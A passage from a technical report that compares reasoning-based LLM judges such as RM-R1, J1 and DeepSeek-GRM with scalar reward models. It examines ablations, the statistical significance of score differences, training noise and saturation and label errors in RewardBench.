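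The distilled judge is 2.1 points behind RM-R1, but reinforcement learning explains only part of that gap, because RM-R1 also trained on about 64,000 more pairs. Those pairs raised the answer-only judge's average by 0.6 points. If they help a reasoning judge equally, reinforcement learning accounts for about 1.5 points of the 3.8-point total gain, and reasoning copied from Claude and o3 accounts for the other 2.3. By the same estimate, reinforcement learning adds 2.0 points and copied reasoning 5.1 on RMB, where the total gain is largest. On RM-Bench, reinforcement learning adds more than copied reasoning, 2.2 points compared with 1.5.

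This estimate would be firmer if Chen and colleagues had included a judge distilled on all 73,000 pairs. More explanations might have closed some of the remaining gap, though Claude and o3 would have had to write eight times as many. The answer-only judge is the closest substitute for the missing scalar model because it also gives its output in one step. Unlike a scalar model, however, it sees both answers together, and its verdict can change with their order.

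Even so, the answer-only judge helps explain RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM. It scores 75.4 on RM-Bench without writing any reasoning, 4.5 points above INF-ORM. The finished RM-R1 judge built on the same base model leads INF-ORM by 8.2 points, so more than half of that lead was achievable with a newer base model and cleaner pairs.

After distillation and then answer-only training, the judge no longer writes explanations. It scores only 0.4 points more than the judge that never saw the teachers' explanations, and on RMB it drops from 72.0 to 65.4. Writing the reasoning at test time therefore seems to matter more than having read the teachers' reasoning, although the answer-only stage may have erased what the judge had learned.

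Results on RMB may also overstate the benefit of reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o score 68.9 and 73.8 there without any training as judges, and the answer-only judge's score falls by a point with more training data. Answer-only training may have damaged an ability the base model already had. If so, part of the 7.1-point gain comes from avoiding that damage.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. They report this test only on RewardBench, where the judge trained without a teacher scores 90.8 with the best prompt, about the same as the answer-only judge's 90.9. Starting with distillation raises the first score to 91.4. Most of the improvement is in the Chat section, which rises from 92.3 to 95.3, while Reasoning falls from 96.3 to 95.2. The untrained model scored 95.8 on Chat, so distillation mainly recovered the points lost during reinforcement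 learning.

Distillation also made training steadier. In a 14B model trained without it, judgments grew longer during training and the reward dropped sharply near the end. With distillation first, the reward rose smoothly. One example in the paper suggests that distillation also improved the quality of judgments. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, the judge without distillation preferred the longer, tidier list, while RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and identified symptoms on that list that were not typical. The researchers picked this single example, so it illustrates their explanation but doesn't test it.

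### J1 and EvalPlanner: online training against DPO

J1 has a close rival in EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from Meta that trained on the same 22,000 pairs by two rounds of DPO. In each round, the judge writes several judgments of an item, and training contrasts a good one with a bad one. If p is the probability that the judge in training gives to a text, and p₀ the probability that it gave at the start of the round, the loss is

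loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the scalar score replaced by β times the log of the factor by which training changes a judgment's probability. With β at 0.1, a common value, making the good judgment twice as likely and the bad one half as likely lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. The judgments come from the judge as it was when the round began, so researchers call the method offline. The improved judge writes new ones for the second round. GRPO, which J1 uses, is online because the judge writes new judgments at every step, so training addresses its current mistakes.

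DPO on sampled judgments still uses the outcome of the judge's own attempts, and the DeepSeek paper classes it as offline reinforcement learning. J1 against EvalPlanner is therefore a test of online against offline training, with reasoning on both sides and no stronger teacher's explanations in J1's recipe. Whitehouse and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner-8B | J1-8B | Gain | EvalPlanner-70B | J1-70B | Gain |
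|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 4.8 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 | 6.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 2.7 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 2.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 0.6 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 11.8 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3.0 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 3.9 |

Online training helps the small judge much more than the large one. On the four benchmarks that show each pair in one order, the average gain is 4.8 points at 8B and 0.9 at 70B. On those four, the 70B EvalPlanner beats prompted Llama-3.3-70B by 6.3 points and J1 beats it by 7.2, so offline training achieves nearly seven eighths of J1's gain. EvalPlanner scores higher than J1 on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep.

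The gains on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are harder to interpret because a verdict there counts as correct only if it is right in both orders of the pair. An 8B version of J1 trained on each pair in a single random order scores 36.6 on JudgeBench, which would cut the 11.8-point gain to 6.4. On PPE Correctness, the same rule instead reduces J1-8B's lead over EvalPlanner-8B from 6.2 points to 1.8. J1-8B's verdict changes with the order on 37% of those pairs, compared with 26% for EvalPlanner-8B.

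The prompt doesn't seem to explain J1's advantage. EvalPlanner plans an evaluation and then carries it out, while J1's default prompt just tells the judge to think. With a plan-and-execute prompt, J1-8B loses 1.2 points on PPE Preference and 1.6 on RM-Bench but gains about 2 points on both JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval.

Details of the reward can affect scores more than the choice between online and offline training does at 70B. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts lowered J1-8B's scores by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, and raised its JudgeBench score by 2.9. Tuning EvalPlanner's training as thoroughly as J1's might therefore change the ranking at 70B.

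### DeepSeek: a scalar model with the same base

Only DeepSeek's paper, of the five, includes a Bradley-Terry model built for the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained every model in the next table from Gemma-2-27B. They gave the comparison models "all compatible training data", so the training sets are similar but not identical. PairRM is a scalar model that compares two answers, and CLoud writes a critique before a scalar head produces the score.

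| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (scalar) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM (scalar, pairwise) | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud (critique, then scalar score) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Supervised judge | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement-learned judge (DeepSeek-GRM) | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

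Replacing the scalar model with a supervised judge raises the average by only 0.2 points, because large gains and losses nearly cancel. The judge gains 9.1 points on RMB and 2.8 on RewardBench, but loses 4.2 on PPE Preference and 7.1 on PPE Correctness. Reinforcement learning then adds 1.1 points to the average and improves all four benchmarks, though PPE Correctness by only 0.2. The judge still beats the scalar model on RMB and RewardBench and trails it on both PPE benchmarks.

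The training data may favor the judges. Their supervised stage included general instruction data (ordinary requests with good answers), which a Bradley-Terry model can't use because it learns only from comparisons. Without this data, the supervised judge's average falls 5.5 points to 63.3. That drop is four times DeepSeek-GRM's lead over BTRM, so the lead may come more from the kinds of data a generative model can use than from reinforcement learning.

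Liu and colleagues also report results without the supervised stage's filtered critiques, which were the ones whose grades agreed with the labels. They had left out items that the model always got right, and had generated some of the critiques with a prompt that revealed the correct answer. These results and the main results together give the average score for each combination of the two stages.

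| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtered critiques | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| With filtered critiques | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Imitation alone adds 2.7 points, and reinforcement learning alone adds 2.6. Together they add 3.8, less than the 5.3 expected if their effects were independent, so the judge must learn some of the same things from both. When a paper compares a reinforcement-learned judge only with an untrained one, some of the improvement it attributes to reinforcement learning could have come from imitation. Removing the step in which DeepSeek-GRM writes principles before its critique lowers its score by 2.4 points, more than twice the loss from removing reinforcement learning.

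The 1.1-point gain shrinks to 0.1 points when the judges sample one judgment with some randomness (the reinforcement-learned judge averages 67.9 and the supervised one 67.8). With eight votes, the gap is 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have made DeepSeek-GRM's judgments more useful in combination, while a single sampled judgment is hardly more reliable.

### RRM: the same data with and without reasoning

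*Reward Reasoning Model* compares its model, RRM, with a control called DirectJudge, which uses the same base models, input and training data but gives its verdict immediately. On RewardBench, RRM leads by 0.8 points at 32B (91.2 to 90.4) and by 2.0 points at 7B.

| RRM's lead over DirectJudge | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 0.7 | −4.0 |
| Safety | −4.8 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 10.5 | 7.4 |
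| RewardBench overall | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| PandaLM, agreement with human labels | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit is in the Reasoning section. Outside it, writing out an argument hurts about as often as it helps, and the 32B DirectJudge scores 85.1 on Chat Hard, 4 points more than RRM. The papers' main results show the same pattern across domains, but here the judges share the same base model and training pairs, so differences in data can't be the cause. However, both judges start from models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. DirectJudge has to answer without that reasoning, which may hurt its performance in a way that wouldn't affect a judge built on an ordinary model.

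Longer reasoning also helps when the training method stays the same. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train versions of a 14B RM-R1 judge on identical data, with token limits from 512 to 8,192, and accuracy rose with the limit.

Reinforcement learning changed the wording of RRM's reasoning. The share of the 32B model's judgments containing words typical of self-checking, such as "wait", rose from 53% to 63%, while the share containing phrases that mark breaking a problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. These counts don't show that the extra checking improved the verdicts.

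### ReasonGRM: imitating a reinforcement-learned judge

If reinforcement learning teaches a judge something that supervised training can't, a judge that merely imitates the result should do worse. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, provide a test of this. They started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it on Skywork's 80,000 pairs by GRPO. This judge then wrote several judgments for each pair. Among the correct ones, the team kept the judgment with the highest value of

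R* = (mean token probability of the reasoning) × (mean token probability of the answer)

which favors reasoning that the model finds predictable and that makes it confident of the verdict. They then went back to the original QwQ-32B and trained it to imitate the selected judgments. A last round of GRPO used only the pairs that this imitator still sometimes got wrong.

| Stage | RewardBench |
|---|---|
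| QwQ-32B, prompted | 90.43 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.98 |
| Imitation of selected judgments | 92.11 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on hard pairs | 92.30 |

The imitator roughly matches the judge it learned from, scoring 0.13 points higher. The paper describes its gain as "a further" 1.68 points, but that is relative to untrained QwQ-32B. The final round adds 0.19 points overall, raising Chat by 3.5 but lowering Chat Hard by 2.6 and Safety by 1.0. Reinforcement learning was still useful here because it produced the reasoning the imitator copied.

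Smaller models trained on the same judgments allow a rough comparison with RM-R1. After imitation alone, Qwen2.5-14B scores 89.6 on RewardBench and Qwen2.5-7B scores 84.9. The RM-R1 judges of those sizes score 88.2 and 85.2 after both distillation and reinforcement learning, mostly on pairs from the same Skywork collection. Imitating plenty of good explanations may therefore be able to replace reinforcement learning, at least on RewardBench. The Llama-3.1-8B result suggests the opposite, since it scores 82.1 after imitation compared with 85.7 for J1-8B, though J1 used different pairs. Choosing judgments by R* added only 0.3 to 0.8 points over choosing correct judgments at random.

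### The size of each effect

The next table collects the comparisons. The range covers individual benchmarks, or sections of RewardBench where a paper gives no more than that.

| What changes | Comparison | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score to written judgment | DeepSeek, 27B: BTRM to supervised judge | 0.2 | −7.1 to 9.1 |
| Immediate verdict to reasoned verdict | RRM, 32B (RewardBench) | 0.8 | −4.0 to 7.4 |
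| Answer-only imitation to imitation of a teacher's reasoning | RM-R1, 32B, 9,000 pairs | 2.3 | 0.2 to 5.1 |
| Distillation added before reinforcement learning | RM-R1, 32B (RewardBench) | 0.6 | −1.1 to 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning added after distillation | RM-R1, 32B (estimate) | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added after filtered critiques | DeepSeek, 27B | 1.1 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Offline DPO to online reinforcement learning | J1, 70B (four benchmarks) | 0.9 | −0.5 to 2.7 |
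| Offline DPO to online reinforcement learning | J1, 8B (four benchmarks) | 4.8 | 2.7 to 6.2 |

The rows can't be added together because they use different models and benchmarks, and several of the gains may be due to chance. Not every point gained reflects better judgment, since reinforcement learning can also help by teaching a judge to state its verdict in the required format. Researchers at Meta and Yale later found that it mainly repaired output format. Formatting probably explains little of the gain in RM-R1 and J1, because adding a reward for correct formatting made little difference in both.

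Only the DeepSeek comparison in this table measures the effect of replacing a scalar model with a judge, and *RRC* ran a similar test on a 3B base model. Neither used Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.3-70B, the base models of the judges that most clearly beat older scalar models.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

If distilled judges overfit to their training text, as Chen and colleagues argue, reinforcement learning should help most on tests that differ from the training pairs. Most of RM-R1's pairs come from the Skywork collection, and the 2024 scalar models trained on that collection did far better on RewardBench than on RM-Bench or RMB, so RewardBench is probably the closest of the three to RM-R1's training data.

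RM-R1's total gain over answer-only training grows as benchmarks get further from the training data, from 0.5 points on RewardBench to 7.1 on RMB. But most of the gain on RMB comes from distillation, which is also supervised. The distilled judge scores 72.0 there after 9,000 examples, one point less than the finished RM-R1. Answer-only training, unlike distillation, fails to generalize. Going from 9,000 pairs to the full set raises its RewardBench score by 2.1 points but lowers its RMB score by 1.0. After allowing for the extra data, reinforcement learning adds about 2 points on both of the more distant benchmarks and almost nothing on RewardBench, which gives some support to the claim that it generalizes better.

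In J1, by contrast, the advantage of online training is about twice as large on math as on the other subjects, although it extends to programming, instruction following and science. J1's only training pairs with an answer key come from MATH, so the MATH part of PPE Correctness is closer to its training data than the other four parts. At 70B, J1 beats EvalPlanner by 4.3 points on MATH and by an average of 2.2 on the other parts. At 8B, the margins are 11.0 and 5.2.

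The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing the 8B judges with the Llama model they started from. EvalPlanner-8B gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but got worse on PPE Preference and on four of the five parts of PPE Correctness, including MATH. J1-8B, trained on the same pairs, improved on all of them. At 70B, EvalPlanner improved on all five parts of PPE Correctness and lost only 0.3 points on PPE Preference, so the offline method may fail to generalize only in small judges.

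## How large a score difference must be to count

Many gains in the matched comparisons are under two points. A gain that small counts as evidence only if chance would rarely produce it. At least six things can change a judge's score while the training method stays the same. The two that arise in training are the seed, which fixes the random choices, and the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the team chooses to keep.

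| What can vary | What the papers report |
|---|---|
| Test items | J1 and RM-R1 give accuracies without standard errors |
| Sampled reasoning | J1 and DeepSeek-GRM give sampled scores as well as scores from greedy decoding (always writing the most probable token) |
| Answer order | J1 gives accuracy in each order and the share of verdicts that change |
| Prompt wording | J1 compares two prompts and RM-R1 three, with a training run for each |
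| Training seed | J1 and RM-R1 give one result per setting |
| Checkpoint | J1 keeps the version with the best RewardBench accuracy |

### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Another draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For an accuracy it is

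SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of items the judge gets right and n is the number of independent items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. J1-70B gets 60.0% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right, so its standard error is 2.6 points and its interval runs from about 55 to 65.

RewardBench's score averages four sections of different sizes, so the errors have to be combined:

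SE(average) = ¼ √( Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ )

Here pₖ is the accuracy in section k, nₖ is the number of pairs in that section, and the sum runs over all four. RM-R1's 32B judge scores 95.3 on Chat (358 pairs), 83.1 on Chat Hard (456), 91.9 on Safety (740) and 95.2 on Reasoning (1,431), which gives a standard error of 0.6 points. Chat Hard contributes more than half of the variance, although it has only 15% of the pairs. (The equal weighting of mathematics and code within Reasoning adds less than 0.01 points.)

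RewardBench 2 is noisier, because three of its six domains have fewer than 200 prompts. The same calculation for a Llama-based 8B model that Malik and colleagues trained gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, if we treat the ties score as an ordinary accuracy. The top eight models in their table score between 75.3 and 77.2, so the order of those eight means little.

Greedy decoding can make scores look more precise than they are. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran a vision-language model three times with greedy decoding and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on each of five tasks. But all three runs used the same items, so the standard deviation doesn't include error from the choice of items, which the paper calls the dominant source of uncertainty.

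An example from Miller shows why greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total error either. Suppose the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of a question's score is 1/4. With greedy decoding, the model gets every question above 0.5 right and every other question wrong, and the variance is still 1/4. Sampling four answers per question and averaging their scores cuts it to 1/8. Unlike averaging, voting may change the expected accuracy as well as the noise.

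### Two judges on the same pairs

If two teams report only their accuracies, the standard error of the difference between judges A and B is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

On JudgeBench, J1-70B scores 60.0% (210 pairs correct) and EvalPlanner-70B scores 56.6% (198 pairs). Their standard errors are 2.62 and 2.65 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. J1's 3.4-point lead is 0.9 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +11 points.

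This calculation treats the judges as if they had sat different exams. In fact they judged the same 350 pairs, and some pairs are hard for both. McNemar's test uses that information by discarding every pair on which both judges were right or both were wrong. Let b be the number of pairs that only J1 got right and c the number that only EvalPlanner got right. If the judges are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, and

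χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The published accuracies fix b − c at 12, but b + c could be anything from 12 to 292. For the lead to be significant, b + c can be at most 36, so one judge would have to be right and the other wrong on only about a tenth of the pairs. That seems unlikely, since J1-70B changes its own verdict on 20.6% of these pairs when somebody swaps the answers.

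Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Miller's formulas give the same result when the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. If judges behave similarly, the paired standard error on JudgeBench is about 2.6 points, and J1's lead is still only 1.3 standard errors. The true gap would need to be about 7.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level.

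RM-R1's last ablation step, which adds distillation before reinforcement learning, raises the RewardBench average from 90.8 to 91.4. This gain of 0.6 points is about one standard error of a single score and is smaller than the unpaired standard error of the difference, which is 0.9. The section scores imply that the final judge got about 15 more pairs right in Chat, Chat Hard and Safety combined but about 16 fewer in Reasoning, so the total number of correct pairs hardly changed. The average rose because one Chat pair counts about four times as much as one Reasoning pair.

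McNemar's test weights every pair equally, so a paired test of the RewardBench average has to work section by section:

SE(paired) = ¼ √( Σ [ bₖ + cₖ − (bₖ − cₖ)² / nₖ ] / nₖ² )

with bₖ and cₖ counted within section k. In the most favorable case, the two judges would differ only on the 31 or so pairs that the section scores require. The standard error would fall to about 0.26 points, and a gain of 0.6 would be significant. But two separately trained judges would have to agree on 99% of the pairs, so in practice pairing is unlikely to rescue this result.

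Either test needs a file listing whether each judge was right on each item. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, runs paired tests on such files. Averaging several sampled judgments per item would make still smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaged samples. RM-R1's finished models are public, so anyone could regenerate their verdicts, but testing the ablation would also require verdicts from the judge trained without distillation.

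### Comparisons that share a prompt

The formulas above assume independent items, but RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt reuse the same six texts. A judge that can't distinguish superposition from entanglement will probably fail several of the comparisons for a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. Nine failures on one prompt provide much less information than failures on nine different prompts.

If the results of two comparisons on the same prompt have an average correlation of ρ, the true standard error is √(1 + 8ρ) times the naive one. The factor is 2.2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 3 for perfect correlation. Miller measured similar factors on other benchmarks: 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each question in ten languages.

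Whether a lead is significant can depend on whether the comparisons are independent. On RM-Bench, J1-70B leads the R1-distilled Llama-70B by 1.9 points, 82.7 to 80.8. If J1's "4K samples" were independent, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 0.87 points, and the lead would be significant. If all comparisons on the same prompt were perfectly correlated, there would be only 1,327 independent observations, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the lead would not be significant.

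The correlation may be much lower for a judge with a strong preference for fancy style. Such a judge tends to get the easy comparisons right and the hard ones wrong on the same prompt, so its errors partly cancel in the average. The right correction can't be calculated from the published totals. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts would account for the correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, resampling whole questions rather than paraphrases of them. PPE Correctness has the same problem on a smaller scale, with five pairs per prompt.

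### Order, decoding and prompts

Whitehouse and colleagues measured how much J1's verdicts depend on the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, J1-8B scores 63.1 in one order and 51.4 in the other. A version rewarded for being right in both orders leans the other way, scoring 52.3 and 64.6. EvalPlanner-8B has a gap of nearly 25 points between the two orders. On PPE Correctness, J1-8B scores 59.2 and 58.4, though swapping the answers changes its verdict on 37% of the pairs. The gap is small there because the team randomized the order of the answers, so a preference for one position cancels out across thousands of pairs. The preference then adds only noise, which the standard error already includes.

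The decoding method can also change scores by several points. When the pointwise J1-70B switches from greedy decoding to a single sampled judgment, its score on the programming part of PPE Correctness falls from 60.7 to 55.7, while its score on the instruction-following part rises from 54.6 to 59.7. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall score only moves from 65.0 to 64.9. With the same switch, DeepSeek-GRM's average drops by 2.0 points, more than the 1.1 points it gained from reinforcement learning.

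Prompt effects are harder to isolate because both papers retrained the judge for each prompt. In RM-R1, the 1.3-point gain from the structured prompt consisted of 0.6 points from asking for weighted criteria and 0.7 from asking the judge to classify the item first. Each gain is about one standard error, and part of it may come from retraining.

### Repeating the training

Retraining a judge with a new seed would produce a slightly different one. No published experiment seems to have done this for J1 or RM-R1, so the evidence on how much the judge would change is indirect.

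In a table by Malik and colleagues, two scalar reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same listed data, learning rate and number of epochs, but score 72.9 and 71.9 on RewardBench 2. Two others, built on an 8B Tülu model and also with matching listed settings, score 60.0 and 59.1. The cause is probably the seed, since the team trained with more than one. These differences of about a point are as large as several of the gains attributed to reinforcement learning.

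For judges, the closest substitute is a set of eight versions of pairwise J1-8B, all trained on the same 22,000 pairs. They differ in the prompt, the reward, the form of the verdict or a minor training setting.

| Benchmark | Lowest of eight | Highest of eight | Range | J1-70B's lead over EvalPlanner-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 59.1 | 60.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 58.3 | 59.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
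| RewardBench | 84.1 | 85.8 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 69.8 | 73.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| JudgeBench | 39.4 | 44.9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 41.0 | 50.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 |

The ranges reflect both noise and the real effects of these changes, and a 70B judge may vary less than an 8B one. Still, at 70B only the lead on PPE Correctness is larger than the range among small variations of one recipe. The main version of J1-8B has the highest RM-Bench score of the eight, so its 5.3-point lead over EvalPlanner-8B on that benchmark may be partly due to chance. The lowest-scoring version would lead by 1.7 points.

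Direct measurements of seed variation exist for other kinds of models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with only the seed changed and found that training variance was about twice the variance usually quoted. *SD-Search* (2026) trained search agents with five seeds each. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for both reinforcement-learned agents and 0.7 for a supervised one, which only slightly supports the paper's remark that reinforcement learning generally varies more. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to this report's subject because it ran an image reward model with five inference seeds, but it gives only averages for the benchmark scores.

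Scores vary more by chance on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest varied by up to 15 points across 20 evaluation seeds.

### Choosing the model on the test set

Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to keep by its overall accuracy on RewardBench, then reported that same accuracy as a result. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. If ten equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score would average 0.6 points above the mean. J1's RewardBench scores of 85.7 and 93.3 are therefore probably a little too high. The scores on the other five benchmarks are less biased because the team didn't use them to choose the version.

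One of Malik and colleagues' tables has a similar problem. It lists the best model for each base model and dataset across all hyperparameters and seeds, so combinations with more training runs had more chances of a lucky score.

### Which margins clear the noise

The standard errors below are calculated from the published accuracies and benchmark sizes. They are deliberately conservative because they ignore pairing and count all comparisons that share a prompt as one observation. Accounting for pairing would reduce them by about 30% if Wang's rule holds for judges. The standard errors don't include training noise or the effect of checkpoint selection.

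| Comparison | Benchmark | Margin | Standard error | Clears two standard errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama) over best RM-R1 | average of three, same weighting | 8.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| Best RM-R1 over INF-ORM | RM-Bench | 13.0 | 1.9 | yes |
| J1-70B over DeepSeek-BTRM | PPE Correctness | 6.2 | 1.3 | yes |
| RM-R1 over answer-only judge | average of three | 3.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Best RM-R1 over INF-ORM | average of three | 2.7 | 0.8 | yes |
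| J1-8B over EvalPlanner-8B | JudgeBench | 11.8 | 3.6 | yes |
| DeepSeek-BTRM over J1-70B | PPE Preference | 2.0 | 0.7 | yes |
| INF-ORM over J1-70B | RewardBench | 1.8 | 0.7 | yes |
| DeepSeek-GRM over DeepSeek-BTRM | average of four | 1.3 | 0.6 | barely |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | PPE Correctness | 2.7 | 1.3 | barely |
| DeepSeek-GRM over its supervised version | average of four | 1.1 | 0.6 | perhaps, with pairing |
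| J1-70B over R1-distilled Llama | RM-Bench | 1.9 | 1.5 | no |
| NVIDIA's judge over Skywork-V2 | JudgeBench | 2.8 | 3.0 | no |
| RRM-32B over DirectJudge | RewardBench | 0.8 | 0.9 | no |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | JudgeBench | 3.4 | 3.7 | no |
| F/S-RM over Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | average of three | 1.1 | 1.2 | no |
| J1-70B over EvalPlanner-70B | FollowBenchEval | 3.9 | 4.6 | no |
| RM-R1's last ablation step | RewardBench | 0.6 | 0.9 | no |
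| ReasonGRM's imitator over its teacher | RewardBench | 0.1 | 0.8 | no |

JudgeLRM beats DeepSeek-R1 by 2.57 points on PandaLM, but that lead is in F1, which these formulas don't cover. An accuracy difference on about 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of roughly 1.9 points, so the lead is probably also too small to count.

Most of the margins that exceed the noise are between models with different bases or training data. RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test items, so any doubt about it must concern the choice of rival and the training pairs. Among the large judges, most comparisons that isolate reinforcement learning show differences that are within the noise or barely above it. The estimate that reinforcement learning adds 1.5 points to RM-R1 after distillation is less certain than the table's entries, because it subtracts one noisy difference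 from another and has a standard error of about 1.1.

Training noise could still overturn the leads that narrowly pass. If each training run adds an independent error of 0.7 points, as the near-identical scalar models suggest, the standard error of DeepSeek-GRM's 1.3-point lead over BTRM rises from 0.6 to 1.1, and the lead no longer counts. J1-70B's 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness would also fall short without pairing, at 1.7 standard errors, and would barely reach two with pairing.

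## Benchmark saturation and contamination

A statistically significant margin can still be misleading if top scores on the benchmark are already near the maximum, some of its labels are wrong, or a model was exposed to its questions during training. All three problems occur in the benchmarks that papers use to compare judges with scalar reward models, and they affect the two kinds of model to different degrees.

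### RewardBench near its ceiling

The best open models passed 90 on RewardBench in mid-2024. Skywork's 27B model reached 93.8 that autumn, and INF-ORM reached 95.1 by the end of the year. In July 2025, the Llama-based Skywork-V2 scored 96.4 and its experimental version scored 97.8. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which tracks published scores, still listed the experimental version first. The reinforcement-learned judges have scored lower. J1-70B reached 93.3 in 2025, and the 8B version of F/S-RM reached 92.0 in 2026.

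At 97.8, a model has so few errors left that mistakes in the labels start to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 15 mislabeled items in the Chat section. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. According to the audit, RewardBench's team took prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot evaluation, picked two models with very different win rates, and labeled the stronger model's answer as chosen. People checked the ranking, but without a separate rubric for content. In one disputed pair, the rejected answer describes the summit of Everest from the perspective the prompt requested, while the chosen answer opens with a disclaimer about being an AI and then speculates in the third person.

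If the audit is right, a perfect judge would score 95.8 on Chat, which would lower its overall score by about one point. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model from 2024, scores 99.2 on Chat. It therefore missed only three pairs and must agree with at least 12 of the 15 disputed labels. In some of these pairs, the chosen answer is simply the longer one, such as a detailed paragraph in response to a request for a brief description. Such errors favor models that reward length, as many scalar models did in 2024.

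Ahrabian and colleagues found far fewer errors. They sampled 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students in language processing judge each one. The students' judgments matched 98% of the labels, which implies one bad label in the sample. The two findings are compatible because a sample drawn from the models' mistakes will rarely include pairs that both the models and the label get wrong, and InternLM2's Chat score suggests that such pairs exist. One error in 50 is also consistent with a true rate as high as 10%.

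### Gains that stayed on RewardBench

Liu, Zeng and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 open models against their averages on seven newer benchmarks. Overall, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to have higher averages. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the averages could rise, fall or stay the same.

Their full results show which benchmark scores changed. They include 24 scalar models older than Skywork-V2. Six of these score between 80 and 85 on RewardBench, and nine score above 93. The table gives the average for each group.

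| Benchmark | Six models at 80–85 | Nine models above 93 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 94.0 | 11.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 53.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 57.9 | 61.3 | 3.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.2 | 64.3 | 3.1 |
| RM-Bench | 68.2 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
| RMB | 65.0 | 65.3 | 0.3 |
| PPE Preference | 61.1 | 60.8 | −0.3 |

A gain of 11.4 points on RewardBench came with an average gain of 1.7 points on the other benchmarks, excluding RewardBench 2. One outlier, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, lowers that average. It scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3 on PPE Preference and 53.4 on RMB, which is close to chance and may reflect a fault in how the team ran it. Without this model, the average gain is still only 2.6 points.

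The most likely explanation is shared training data. Most of the nine high scorers are Skywork models or related ones, and what they learned helped more on RewardBench than on other tests. So when a 2024 scalar model beats a judge on RewardBench, that is weak evidence that it would beat the judge on other tests.

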